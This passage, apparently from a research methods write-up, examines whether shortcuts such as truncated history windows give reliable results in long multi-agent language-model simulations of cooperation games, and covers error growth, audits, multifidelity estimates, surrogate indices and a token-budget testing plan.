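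Some evidence suggests that groups of language models amplify differences between runs. When Shimao and colleagues repeated health-policy discussions with identical prompts, the distance between runs grew by about 2 to 10 percent a round, depending on the committee's roles and models. These figures are averages and include new random variation from the providers' servers, so they are not estimates of L, but they suggest that growth of a few percent a round is realistic. In a separate test without that variation, small changes in wording often affected more decisions when the agents discussed the case for 20 rounds than when they judged it once, independently.

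### Groups that can tip either way

Errors can stay small for a while and then grow suddenly if a group has two stable outcomes. Itkin analyses an opinion game in which agents tend to join the majority. If m is the lead of one opinion over the other, as a fraction of the group, the lead in the next round is

tanh(βm),

where β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If β is below 1, any lead shrinks and the group returns to an even split. If β is above 1, the even split is unstable, and the group moves to one of two outcomes in which most agents agree.

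Suppose cooperation spreads in the same way, with β = 1.5. A group that starts at 50.5 percent cooperation ends at 93 percent, and one that starts at 49.5 percent ends at 7 percent. The gap starts at 1 percentage point and grows to 8 points after five rounds, 49 after ten and 85 after fifteen. Near the even split, a gap grows by about half in each round, but the same rule shrinks a small gap by about a quarter per round where 80 percent of agents cooperate. A researcher who tested a shortcut only on groups that began with plenty of cooperation would see its errors fade and might conclude that they always fade.

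Liu and colleagues found two outcomes of this kind in the Traveler's Dilemma, using the version of Mistral-7B they had trained on future-focused reasoning. With windows of 5, 20 and 40 rounds, one or two of the eight runs ended up defecting while the others cooperated. At 20 rounds, cooperation averaged 74.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 45.2 points. A shortcut that slightly changed the early moves could change how many groups reach each outcome. With so few runs, a researcher could easily miss this change or mistake it for chance.

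A small change can affect policy discussions just as unevenly. The accumulated difference in the agents' preferences was nearly seven times as large in the most affected discussion as in the typical one, among the 15 altered discussions that Shimao and Khern-am-nuai continued to the end.

### Rare and late events

Suppose a researcher makes 20 shortcut runs of 50 rounds and none of them collapses. This is encouraging, but it leaves room for a high risk of collapse in a longer game. Let h be the hazard, which is the probability that a group collapses in the next round if it has survived so far. If h is the same in every round, the chance of seeing no collapse in all 1,000 rounds is (1 − h)^1000. The largest hazard that the result doesn't rule out at the 5 percent level is the one for which

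(1 − h)^1000 = 0.05,

which gives h ≈ 0.003. The chance of a collapse within 500 rounds is then

1 − (1 − 0.003)^500 ≈ 0.78.

With this hazard, only four or five of 20 shortcut runs would survive a 500-round study. The researcher would usually notice a hazard this high, because all 20 runs would survive the short test only 5 percent of the time. A hazard of 0.001 is much easier to miss, because all 20 runs would survive the short test 37 percent of the time. About eight of them would still collapse within 500 rounds.

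The researcher would need about 29,200 rounds without a collapse to show that the risk over 500 rounds is below 5 percent. If the hazard is constant, these rounds can be divided into runs of any length. With five agents and 400 tokens a round, 585 full runs of 50 rounds would use about 1.5 billion input tokens, while 59 full runs of 500 rounds would use 14.8 billion. But the short runs can replace the long ones only if the hazard stays the same after round 50.

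The hazard can rise as something in the game runs out. In the fishery example with a total catch of 51 tons, no run collapses in the first five months and every run collapses in the sixth. Gupta and colleagues added a second way to fail, in which an agent consumes a fixed amount each round and starves when its savings fall below zero. An agent with 20 units of savings that harvests half a unit less than it consumes each round starves in round 41, so a 40-round test would record no deaths. In their preliminary work with rule-based agents, behaviour under weak penalties could look stable at first and diverge only after the stock had run down.

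The hazard can also fall over time. The closest evidence concerns single AI agents working on tasks of different lengths. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that a constant hazard could explain why success rates decline on longer tasks. If so, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so 80 percent becomes 64 percent. Ord offered this as a baseline for comparison, and later concluded that the hazard probably declines as a task goes on.

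*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that comparing different tasks can't establish that the hazard falls within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern even if each task's hazard is constant. The same thing can happen in a cooperation study. Suppose half the groups have a 10 percent chance of collapsing in every round and the other half never collapse. About a third of all groups collapse in the first ten rounds. If we estimate a constant hazard from those rounds, we predict that almost no groups will survive 500 rounds, but half of them do. The average hazard falls because the fragile groups drop out, although no group becomes safer.

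How long agents expect an interaction to last can also affect their behaviour. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested language models in ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma matches and recorded the round in which each agent first defected. They then checked whether agents first defected earlier in later sets of matches, as people do when they learn to anticipate the end of the game. A test with a single set of matches can't show this change. The researchers also found that several reasoning models responded more to their partner's behaviour after a brief reminder to maximize their total payoff across all rounds.

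### Studies that changed the number of rounds

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) ran their main experiment for 20 rounds and repeated it with 10 and 30. In each run, ten agents using the same model had to complete tasks that required information held by others. Agents lost nothing by sharing information, and their instructions were to maximize the group's total revenue, so this was not a social dilemma. The table shows the average number of tasks completed for five of the eight models, and that number as a percentage of what a perfectly cooperative rule achieved in the same number of rounds.

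| Model | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 76.6 (77%) | 161.0 (79%) | 261.6 (83%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.6 (76%) | 84.4 (41%) | 215.0 (68%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.0 (66%) | 132.0 (65%) | 190.2 (61%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.8 (66%) | 75.2 (37%) | 122.6 (39%) |
| o3 | 15.2 (15%) | 34.4 (17%) | 80.0 (25%) |
| Perfect play | 100 | 204 | 314 |

The ranking of the models mostly held between 10 and 30 rounds, with only two pairs of neighbouring models changing places. But the differences between models changed a great deal. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 completed the same number of tasks over 10 rounds, but Claude Sonnet 4 completed 55 percent more over 30. In 30 rounds, o3 completed more than five times as many tasks as in 10. A researcher who assumed that o3 would stay at 15 percent of perfect play would have predicted 48 completed tasks in 30 rounds, but it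 completed 80.

DeepSeek-R1's share of perfect play dropped sharply at 20 rounds and then mostly recovered, though Yadav and colleagues describe it as stable. Its 20-round results varied widely between runs, so the drop may have little to do with the number of rounds.

Yadav and colleagues think o3 needed the extra rounds to overcome poor coordination at the start. Agents also keep the information they share, so it spreads through the group and makes later tasks easier. Another possible explanation is that agents in the 30-round games acted differently from the beginning, because every prompt showed the current round and the total number of rounds. Comparing the first ten rounds of these games with the complete 10-round games would help separate the two explanations.

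Gupta and colleagues ran each condition of their shared-resource simulations ten times, for at most 50 rounds. They chose that limit partly to save money and partly because most groups in preliminary runs had collapsed by about that point. Such a limit is sensible when groups do collapse. In the environment where the resource grew quickly, groups using Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds, so little was lost by stopping at 50. DeepSeek-R1 groups often reached round 50, so the results don't show how much longer they would have lasted. The researchers acknowledge that the 50-round limit may have hidden slower changes in the agents' norms.

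Neither study compared a shortcut with full runs, but they show that a simulation's length can change its result even when the agents' memory stays the same. So a shortcut that matches full runs over 10 or 50 rounds may fail to reproduce changes that come later.

### Games that settle early

A short test is much more informative in some games because nothing important happens after the first few rounds. When given any history, several of the models that Liu and colleagues tested cooperated in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Something may also pull a group back towards a particular outcome, which keeps errors from growing. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) describes discussions in which each agent has an underlying belief that keeps influencing its answers. The agents' answers could move outside the range of their first answers, but they settled within the range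 of those beliefs.

Surviving to the end of a test doesn't show that a group has settled. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, compared seven ways of prompting agents in a version of GovSim without communication. The shared resource stabilized within a few rounds with their own method but declined over the 12 rounds with the other six. One of those six still lasted 84 percent of the maximum time in the fishery, so survival alone made it look fairly successful. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) reports a similar unfinished decline in contributions. Agents first invested about 55 percent of what they had, and that share fell by about 3 percentage points a round over ten rounds. At that pace it would reach zero before round 20, so the decline must slow at some point, but ten rounds are too few to show where.

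To check whether a game has settled, the researcher should plot the cooperation rate separately for each block of rounds, because a running average hides late changes. If agents cooperate 80 percent of the time for 50 rounds and 20 percent of the time for the next ten, the running average is still 70 percent. The running average is also unreliable at the start, as Hashemi and colleagues point out about their song recommendations, because the first values depend on only a few choices.

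A flat line in a short test does not rule out a slow drift. A drift of 0.011 points a round would add up to about 5 points between rounds 50 and 500. In a 50-round test, the average for rounds 36–50 would differ from the average for rounds 21–35 by only 0.17 points, which is far too little to detect with a practical number of runs.

A researcher can get stronger evidence by disturbing the game, for example by forcing one agent to defect in round 30 and checking whether the full and shortcut runs both return to their earlier cooperation rates. Starting some runs from a history of cooperation and others from a history of defection would show whether there is more than one stable outcome. The test also has to run, with the shortcut active throughout, until the shared resource, the agents' savings and anything else that builds up or runs down have stopped changing.

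Agents may change their norms even after their behavior seems to have settled. In the simulations of Gupta and colleagues, the harvests of the DeepSeek-R1 groups became fairly stable by rounds 15 to 20, but after round 40 the groups cautiously raised the harvesting effort their norms allowed. The simulation ended at round 50.

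## What can be checked beyond the longest affordable full run?

In the running example, one full run of 500 rounds uses as many tokens as 98 full runs of 50 rounds. A researcher who has enough tokens for a good 50-round comparison may therefore have to rely on the shortcut for the other 450 rounds. Several partial checks can cover those later rounds, but each requires an assumption in place of the missing full runs.

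### Shadow audits

In a shadow audit, the researcher picks random steps of a shortcut run and asks the full agent what it would do there. The software records the answers without using them, so the run continues as if nobody had asked. Zheng and colleagues built such audits into prototype simulation, in which most agents copy a weighted mix of decisions from similar agents. Their corrected estimate of the share of N agents choosing an option, such as cooperation, is

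(1/N) Σ hᵢ + (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ)/ψᵢ.

The first sum covers all agents, and hᵢ is the weight the shortcut gives to the option for agent i. The second sum covers only the audited agents, where zᵢ is 1 if the language model chose the option when asked directly and 0 otherwise, and ψᵢ is the probability that agent i was picked for an audit.

Suppose 1,000 agents copy their decisions, and each gives cooperation a weight of 0.7. The researcher audits 50 of them, each picked with probability 0.05, and finds that 30 cooperate when the shortcut predicted 35. Each audited agent represents 20 agents, so the shortfall of 5 corresponds to 100 agents, and the estimated cooperation rate falls from 70 to 60 percent.

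The correction is right on average even if the copied decisions are poor, though poor copies make it noisier. It requires every unqueried agent to have a known, nonzero chance of being audited. Zheng and colleagues show that, without random audits or an assumption that similar agents decide alike, two language models could give the same answers for every queried agent and opposite answers for all the others, and no method could tell them apart. A researcher who audits only the first 300 rounds has the same problem with the last 200.

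In the test with 10,000 agents and 12,300 queries, the divergence from the full run was 0.075 without the correction and 0.019 with it. Part of this improvement probably came from better use of the other queries, because the audits also guided where the system placed later ones. The share of agents whose recorded decision matched the full run rose from 58.4 to 65.9 percent, which the correction can't explain because it changes only the reported totals.

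For a history window, the calculation is simpler if every decision has the same chance of an audit. Suppose shortcut agents cooperate in 62 percent of decisions. In 100 audited decisions, the full agent defects 12 times where the shortcut agent cooperated and cooperates 4 times where it defected. The corrected rate is 62 − 12 + 4 = 54 percent. Audits use many more tokens than shortcut decisions because each prompt has to contain the complete record of the run so far. In a 500-round run with 400 tokens a round, an average audited decision takes 100,200 tokens, compared with about 7,850 with a 20-round window.

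The corrected rate measures how often full agents would cooperate in the situations that the shortcut run reached, but a full run might never reach those situations. Suppose two players normally copy each other's last move, and one defects by accident in round 100. A full agent would retaliate, but the shortcut agent ignores this one defection and keeps cooperating. The shortcut run ends with cooperation in 999 of its 1,000 decisions, and a full agent would have decided differently in only one of them. In a full run, the players would take turns defecting from then on, and the cooperation rate would be 60 percent.

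An audit of 25 random decisions would miss the one wrong decision 97.5 percent of the time. Even if the researcher audited every decision, the correction would be 0.1 points, while the true difference is 40. Audits estimate the new error a shortcut makes at each step, but not how much earlier errors grow. A small average error is not reassuring if the full and shortcut agents disagree mainly after defections, so it helps to audit every decision that follows a defection and a small random share of the rest. Dividing by ψᵢ corrects for the uneven sampling.

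### A few full-length runs

Even two full runs of 500 rounds can provide strong evidence against a shortcut. If the shortcut made no difference and exactly two of 32 runs collapsed, any two would be equally likely to be the ones that did. If 30 of those runs used the shortcut and two were full runs, the chance that both collapses would be in the full runs is 1 in 496.

Agreement between full and shortcut runs is much weaker evidence. If a fifth of full runs collapse and shortcut runs never do, two full runs will still both survive 64 percent of the time. A comparison of averages can also miss errors. With a standard deviation of 15 points, a t-test finds a significant difference only if the average of two full runs differs from that of 30 shortcut runs by at least about 22 points. The test would detect a true error of 30 points about three-quarters of the time, but an error of 15 points only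 about a quarter of the time. To claim equivalence with these runs, the researcher would need a margin of about 33 points.

Researchers can also use a full-length run to test the shortcut one decision at a time. A 500-round run with five agents contains 2,500 decisions, each with a history that full agents produced. They can show the shortcut agent each history through its window and compare its decision with the original. This one-step comparison covers the situations that a shadow audit can't reach and takes only about 7,850 tokens per decision, but decisions from one run aren't independent tests.

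Engineers have a similar problem when one accurate simulation of airflow takes as long as many rough ones. Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger (2018), in *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization*, describe ways to combine the two, which they call multifidelity methods. Suppose there are n full runs and a larger number M of shortcut runs, and n of the shortcut runs start from the same saved openings as the full runs. The estimate of average cooperation in full runs is

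F̄ₙ + α(S̄_M − S̄ₙ),

where F̄ₙ is the average of the full runs, S̄ₙ the average of the shortcut runs with matching openings, and S̄_M the average of all the shortcut runs. The weight α depends on how closely the two kinds of run move together. Suppose two full runs average 48 percent cooperation, the two matching shortcut runs 66 percent and all 30 shortcut runs 60 percent. The two openings were apparently favourable to cooperation, so with α = 0.8 the estimate falls from 48 to 43.2 percent.

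The shortcut doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. If it overstates cooperation by 20 points in every run, the error cancels when one shortcut average is subtracted from the other. The method instead needs full and shortcut runs from the same opening to have correlated results. If ρ is their correlation and c is the cost of a shortcut run divided by that of a full run, the method is better than spending everything on full runs only if

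√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√c < 1.

A 500-round run with a 20-round window uses 7.8 percent as many tokens as a full run, so the correlation has to be above 0.52 for shortcut runs to improve the estimate at the same token budget. With 1.5 billion tokens, the researcher could make about six full runs and estimate the average with a standard error of 6.1 points. Four full runs and 25 shortcut runs would use about as many tokens and give a standard error of 5.1 points if the correlation were 0.8, but 7.2 points if it were 0.3.

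A correlation of 0.8 after 500 rounds may be optimistic, because runs from the same opening often diverge. Two pairs of runs are too few to check it, since a straight line fits any two points and the measured correlation will nearly always be exactly 1 or −1. The researcher could measure the correlation in 50-round pairs, but would have to assume that it doesn't fall in later rounds. The 50-round full runs also can't replace the full-length ones in the formula, which is unbiased only because some full runs reach the horizon of interest.

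### Full segments from late states

An audit tests one decision by one agent, so it can't show how several full agents would respond to each other late in a game. To find out, the researcher can save the state of a shortcut run at round 450, including the complete record that the agents couldn't see. The group then plays twice from that state, for 20 rounds each time, first with the window and then with the complete record in every prompt.

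The full segment takes 18.4 million tokens, about a fourteenth of a full run. Auditing 100 decisions in the same rounds would use as many tokens, but in the segment's 100 decisions, agents can respond to earlier ones. Prompt caching can lower the price considerably because all the segment's prompts begin with the same 450 rounds. If cooperation changes in the full segments but not in the windowed ones, the missing history affects cooperation at that stage of the game. As in a short comparison, the researcher needs segments from many separate runs and repeated continuations to measure chance variation.

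This check assumes that a group of full agents could have reached the saved state. In the Trust Game, agents cooperated substantially more when Liu and colleagues replaced most of the real record with invented cooperation. If a window has kept a group cooperating for 450 rounds, full agents given that record may well continue to cooperate. The two segments would then agree, even if a group of full agents would have stopped cooperating by round 100.

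Restoring the record may also be an incomplete fix, because agents that write notes for themselves will still have the notes they wrote while most of the history was hidden. The researcher could ask them to rewrite the notes after reading the complete record, but the new notes would still differ from notes written along the way with the full history visible.

Starting points matter because most of a long run may be uneventful. Peherstorfer and colleagues call it filtering when a fast, approximate model is used to decide where to run a slower, more accurate one. Here, the researcher could start some segments where cooperation is rising or falling in the shortcut runs, and others at random points in case the shortcut missed an important change. If a full-length run is available, windowed segments can also start from its late states. Each 20-round windowed segment takes only 0.8 million tokens,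 so the researcher can repeat it many times.

### Several strengths of compression

Another approach is to weaken the shortcut gradually and see whether the results stop changing. For a window, this means running 500 rounds with 20, 40, 80 and 160 rounds of history. In the running example, these runs take 19.6, 38.4, 73.7 and 134.6 million tokens respectively. If cooperation no longer changes between the longest windows, the researcher may suppose that the complete history would give the same result.

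In some engineering simulations, theory predicts how quickly the error shrinks as the calculation becomes finer, so researchers have a reason to extrapolate. Nobody has derived such a rule for language models and their histories. The cooperation rates that Liu and colleagues measured show that a few matching results can be misleading.

| Game and model | 2 rounds | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
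| Trust Game, Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8% | 50.8% | 47.0% | 32.8% | 45.7% | 8.3% | 6.9% |
| Public goods, Gemma-3-12B | 74.0% | 71.0% | 75.4% | 75.0% | 63.1% | 59.8% | 53.0% |
| Trust Game, Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 39.2% | 40.2% | 39.3% | 37.6% | 38.3% | 34.8% |

Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rate seemed to settle at just under 50 percent with windows of 2, 5 and 20 rounds, but fell to 8.3 percent with 40. Gemma-3-12B's rate was stable up to 10 rounds and then declined. Mistral-7B's results hardly changed across the windows tested. That is better evidence that a longer window wouldn't change the result, but even the longest one tested left out most of the history.

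The last step, from the longest window to the complete history, can also differ from the others, because only the complete history contains an agreement made in round 1. The researcher can test for this by adding the first few rounds to each window. The approach suits summaries less well, since a longer summary isn't always closer to a transcript. For stand-in agents, the equivalent test is to gradually increase the share of decisions that the language model makes.

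A trend across compression strengths is most useful as a warning. If cooperation is still changing at the longest affordable window, the researcher has no basis for using a shorter window. Even if it has stopped changing, the researcher should confirm this with a few full segments or audits before relying on it.

### Long full runs on a cheaper model

If a cheaper model costs a tenth as much per token, a researcher can do 20 full-length runs with it for the price of two with the original model. The researcher can then compare the shortcut with full runs over all 500 rounds, provided that the cheaper model accepts prompts of 200,000 tokens. Because these runs use a different model from the one being studied, the comparison helps only if the shortcut affects both models in the same way.

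Two models from the same family can respond very differently. The table shows cooperation rates from Liu and colleagues' experiments with a smaller and a larger version of GPT-OSS.

| Game | GPT-OSS-20B, 2 rounds | GPT-OSS-20B, 80 rounds | GPT-OSS-120B, 2 rounds | GPT-OSS-120B, 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 92.1% | 20.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Public goods | 43.5% | 5.2% | 75.4% | 4.0% |
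| Traveler's Dilemma | 42.0% | 2.7% | 92.8% | 12.6% |
| Trust Game | 28.7% | 3.4% | 92.7% | 7.3% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a 2-round window made no difference to the larger model, but tests on the smaller model would lead a researcher to reject it. In the other three games, the smaller model shows the right direction but greatly understates the effect. Its cooperation falls by 25 to 39 points, compared with 71 to 85 for the larger model, partly because it cooperated less to begin with. Correcting the larger model's results by the smaller model's error would still leave a large error.

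Testing several cheap models is therefore better than testing one. A shortcut that changes cooperation in any of them deserves closer checks on the intended model. Finding no change is encouraging only if the cheap models also respond to one another's defections and to their history.

### Predicting late results from early ones

Economists often have to judge a programme years before its long-term results are known. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) predict those results from early ones, using two sets of data. The first comes from an experiment and records who was treated and their early results, but not their long-term results. The second records early and long-term results for other people, but not whether they were treated. A statistical model fitted to the second set predicts long-term results from early ones, and this prediction is the surrogate index. The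 difference in the average index between treated and untreated people in the experiment is an estimate of the treatment's long-term effect.

They tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. The programme raised average employment by 11.7 percentage points over the first six quarters and by 6.4 points over nine years. A surrogate index estimated the nine-year effect at 6.1 points, using data from those six quarters and the relation between early and late results in three other places.

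*Evaluating for the long term* (2026) uses the term "autosurrogate" for a short-run effect used to estimate the long-run effect on the same outcome. In Riverside, this estimate took more than 25 quarters to come within two standard errors of the true effect. A researcher who finds a 2-point error after 50 rounds and expects the same error after 500 is also using an autosurrogate.

To apply the index to a shortcut, the researcher would use the shortcut as the treatment, the first 50 rounds as the early result and cooperation near round 500 as the late result. Besides a fair comparison in the experiment itself, the index needs two main assumptions, surrogacy and comparability. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes both in terms of the relation between early and late results. Surrogacy means this relation is the same with and without the treatment, and comparability means it is the same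 in the new experiment as in the data used to learn it.

For a history window, surrogacy means that a full run and a shortcut run with the same first 50 rounds can expect the same future. This is unlikely if history matters, because the window keeps removing more of it after round 50. Athey and colleagues give a formula for the resulting error. Let q(s) be the probability that a run with early results s is a shortcut run, and let D(s) be the difference in late cooperation between shortcut and full runs that share those early results. With equal numbers of full and shortcut runs, and if comparability holds, the true long-term effect minus the predicted one is the average of

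D(s) · 4q(s)(1 − q(s)).

If the shortcut passed the short test perfectly, you can't tell from the first 50 rounds which runs used it. Then q(s) is always one half, the factor 4q(s)(1 − q(s)) is 1, and the index predicts no difference, so it misses the whole late effect.

Athey and colleagues point out that the two data sets alone can't reveal a violation of these assumptions. They could test the assumptions in Riverside, where they also had the late results, and surrogacy clearly failed when they used only the first three quarters or fewer. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes another problem: an unobserved factor can affect both early and late results and make the index overestimate the long-term effect. A treatment can even improve early results while making late ones worse. In a cooperation game, agreements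 made in conversation could be an unobserved factor if the researcher records only moves.

The index is more promising when combined with a cheaper model. The researcher can do long full and shortcut runs on that model, then use the late results from both arms to test surrogacy there. The early measures can include retaliation, the remaining stock and broken agreements as well as the cooperation rate. The result applies to the intended model only if the two models are comparable, which the GPT-OSS results give reason to doubt. Athey and colleagues recommend building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. A similar record for common games and models would show when early cooperation has predicted late cooperation well.

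### Games with known answers

For some simple agents, researchers can calculate the result of a long full run without running it. They can use these cases to test whether the software and the checks work, but not to learn how language models behave.

Suppose two rule-based players each cooperate until they can see three defections by their partner in the record, and then retaliate. Each move has a 1 percent chance of being an accidental defection. If the players see the complete record, at least one of them retaliates in 98 percent of 500-round games. If they see only the last 20 rounds, at least one retaliates in about 12 percent of games, because three accidents by the same partner must fall within 20 rounds. In 50-round games, the figures are about 3 percent with the complete record and 1 percent with the 20-round window, so a comparison that short would almost certainly miss the error.

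Late audits would find the error, because by round 400 at least one player has made three accidental defections in 94 percent of the games that haven't already broken down for another reason. A player with the complete record would then defect where the windowed player still cooperates. The researcher can run the whole planned set of checks on this game before spending anything on language models. If the 20-round window passes the checks here, they can't detect an error that builds up slowly from old events. The researcher can test a summary or memory system the same way by giving its output to the rule-based player.

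Blando and colleagues used a known model in this way when they put a language model into Schelling's segregation model, whose original rules could produce a reference for every step within seconds. In GovSim's fishery, the researcher can likewise replace the agents with fixed catches, calculate the month in which the fish stock should collapse, and check that it collapses then in the simulation.

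For stand-in agents, Itkin calculated how far a larger population can reduce the error of using one average agent. If each agent misreads a shared signal independently, the error shrinks until the population reaches about

N* = v/m²,

where m is the average change in an agent's response caused by misreading the signal and v is the variance of that change. Beyond N*, the error stays close to the size of m. With formulas fitted to DeepSeek's answers, N* was about 25,000 agents for spending decisions but only 29 for decisions about whether to work. A researcher can therefore predict, before making a large simulation, that more agents won't remove the error. The prediction is only as good as the fitted formula.

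A game's theoretical equilibrium can't serve as a known answer for checking a shortcut, because it describes how rational players would act, and language models often act differently. A shortcut run that reaches the equilibrium may still differ from what the full run would have produced.

### A budget of 1.5 billion tokens

Suppose the researcher has 1.5 billion input tokens for a 500-round study with five agents, 400 tokens a round and a 20-round window. That is enough for about six full runs of all 500 rounds. The plan below uses the tokens for a combination of checks instead.

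| Part of the plan | Input tokens |
|---|---|
| 2 full runs of 500 rounds | 501 million |
| 80 full runs of 50 rounds | 204 million |
| 80 shortcut runs of 50 rounds | 130 million |
| 30 shortcut runs of 500 rounds | 589 million |
| 760 audited decisions, spread evenly over the long shortcut runs | 76 million |
| Total | 1.5 billion |

The 30 long shortcut runs also provide the study's results, so the checks add about 911 million tokens. Two of these runs should share their first 21 rounds with the two full runs, because the window removes nothing before round 22.

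With a standard deviation of 15 points, 80 runs per arm are enough to test for equivalence within a margin of about 7 points in the short comparison. The shortcut passes TOST if the measured difference is below about 3 points. If the difference is above about 11 points, the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies outside the margin, and the shortcut has clearly failed. A difference between about 3 and 11 points is inconclusive.

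For the audits, a margin of 5 points is realistic if the full and shortcut agents differ in about a fifth of the audited decisions. The standard error of the average difference is then about 1.6 points, so the shortcut passes if that difference is below about 2.3 points and clearly fails if it is above 7.7. Decisions from the same run may have similar errors, so the researcher should calculate the average difference for each run and use the 30 averages in the test, which may give a larger standard error. The audits should also test early and late rounds separately, but with only about 380 decisions in each half, the realistic margin is about 7 points.

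The researcher should start with the short comparison. If the shortcut fails, about 1.17 billion tokens remain for testing a longer window. The researcher must set both the margins and the decision rules before the first run.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The shortcut clearly fails the short comparison | Reject the 20-round window and test a longer one |
| The short comparison is inconclusive | Make a new, larger short comparison before any long runs, and analyse it separately |
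| The short comparison passes, but the audits clearly fail | Don't use the shortcut for 500 rounds. Find the round where the errors begin and test a longer window there |
| The short comparison passes, but the audits are inconclusive | Replace some long shortcut runs with more audits, especially after defections |
| The short comparison and audits pass, but the full-length averages differ by more than 22 points, or both full runs collapse and no shortcut run does | Reject the shortcut for 500 rounds. Show the histories from the full runs to the shortcut agent to find where its decisions differ |
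| All three checks pass, but cooperation in the long shortcut runs changes sharply after round 50 | Start full segments just before the change. A 20-round segment from round 100 costs 4.4 million tokens |
| All three checks pass, and cooperation in the long shortcut runs stays steady | Use the shortcut, and report that the full-length comparison could support a margin of only about 33 points |

Even a perfect shortcut would pass all three checks only about 65 percent of the time, mostly because the short comparison and the audits can be inconclusive by chance, so the researcher should keep some tokens in reserve. If none remain after an inconclusive result, a shorter study that full runs can cover is safer than 500 rounds with an untested shortcut.
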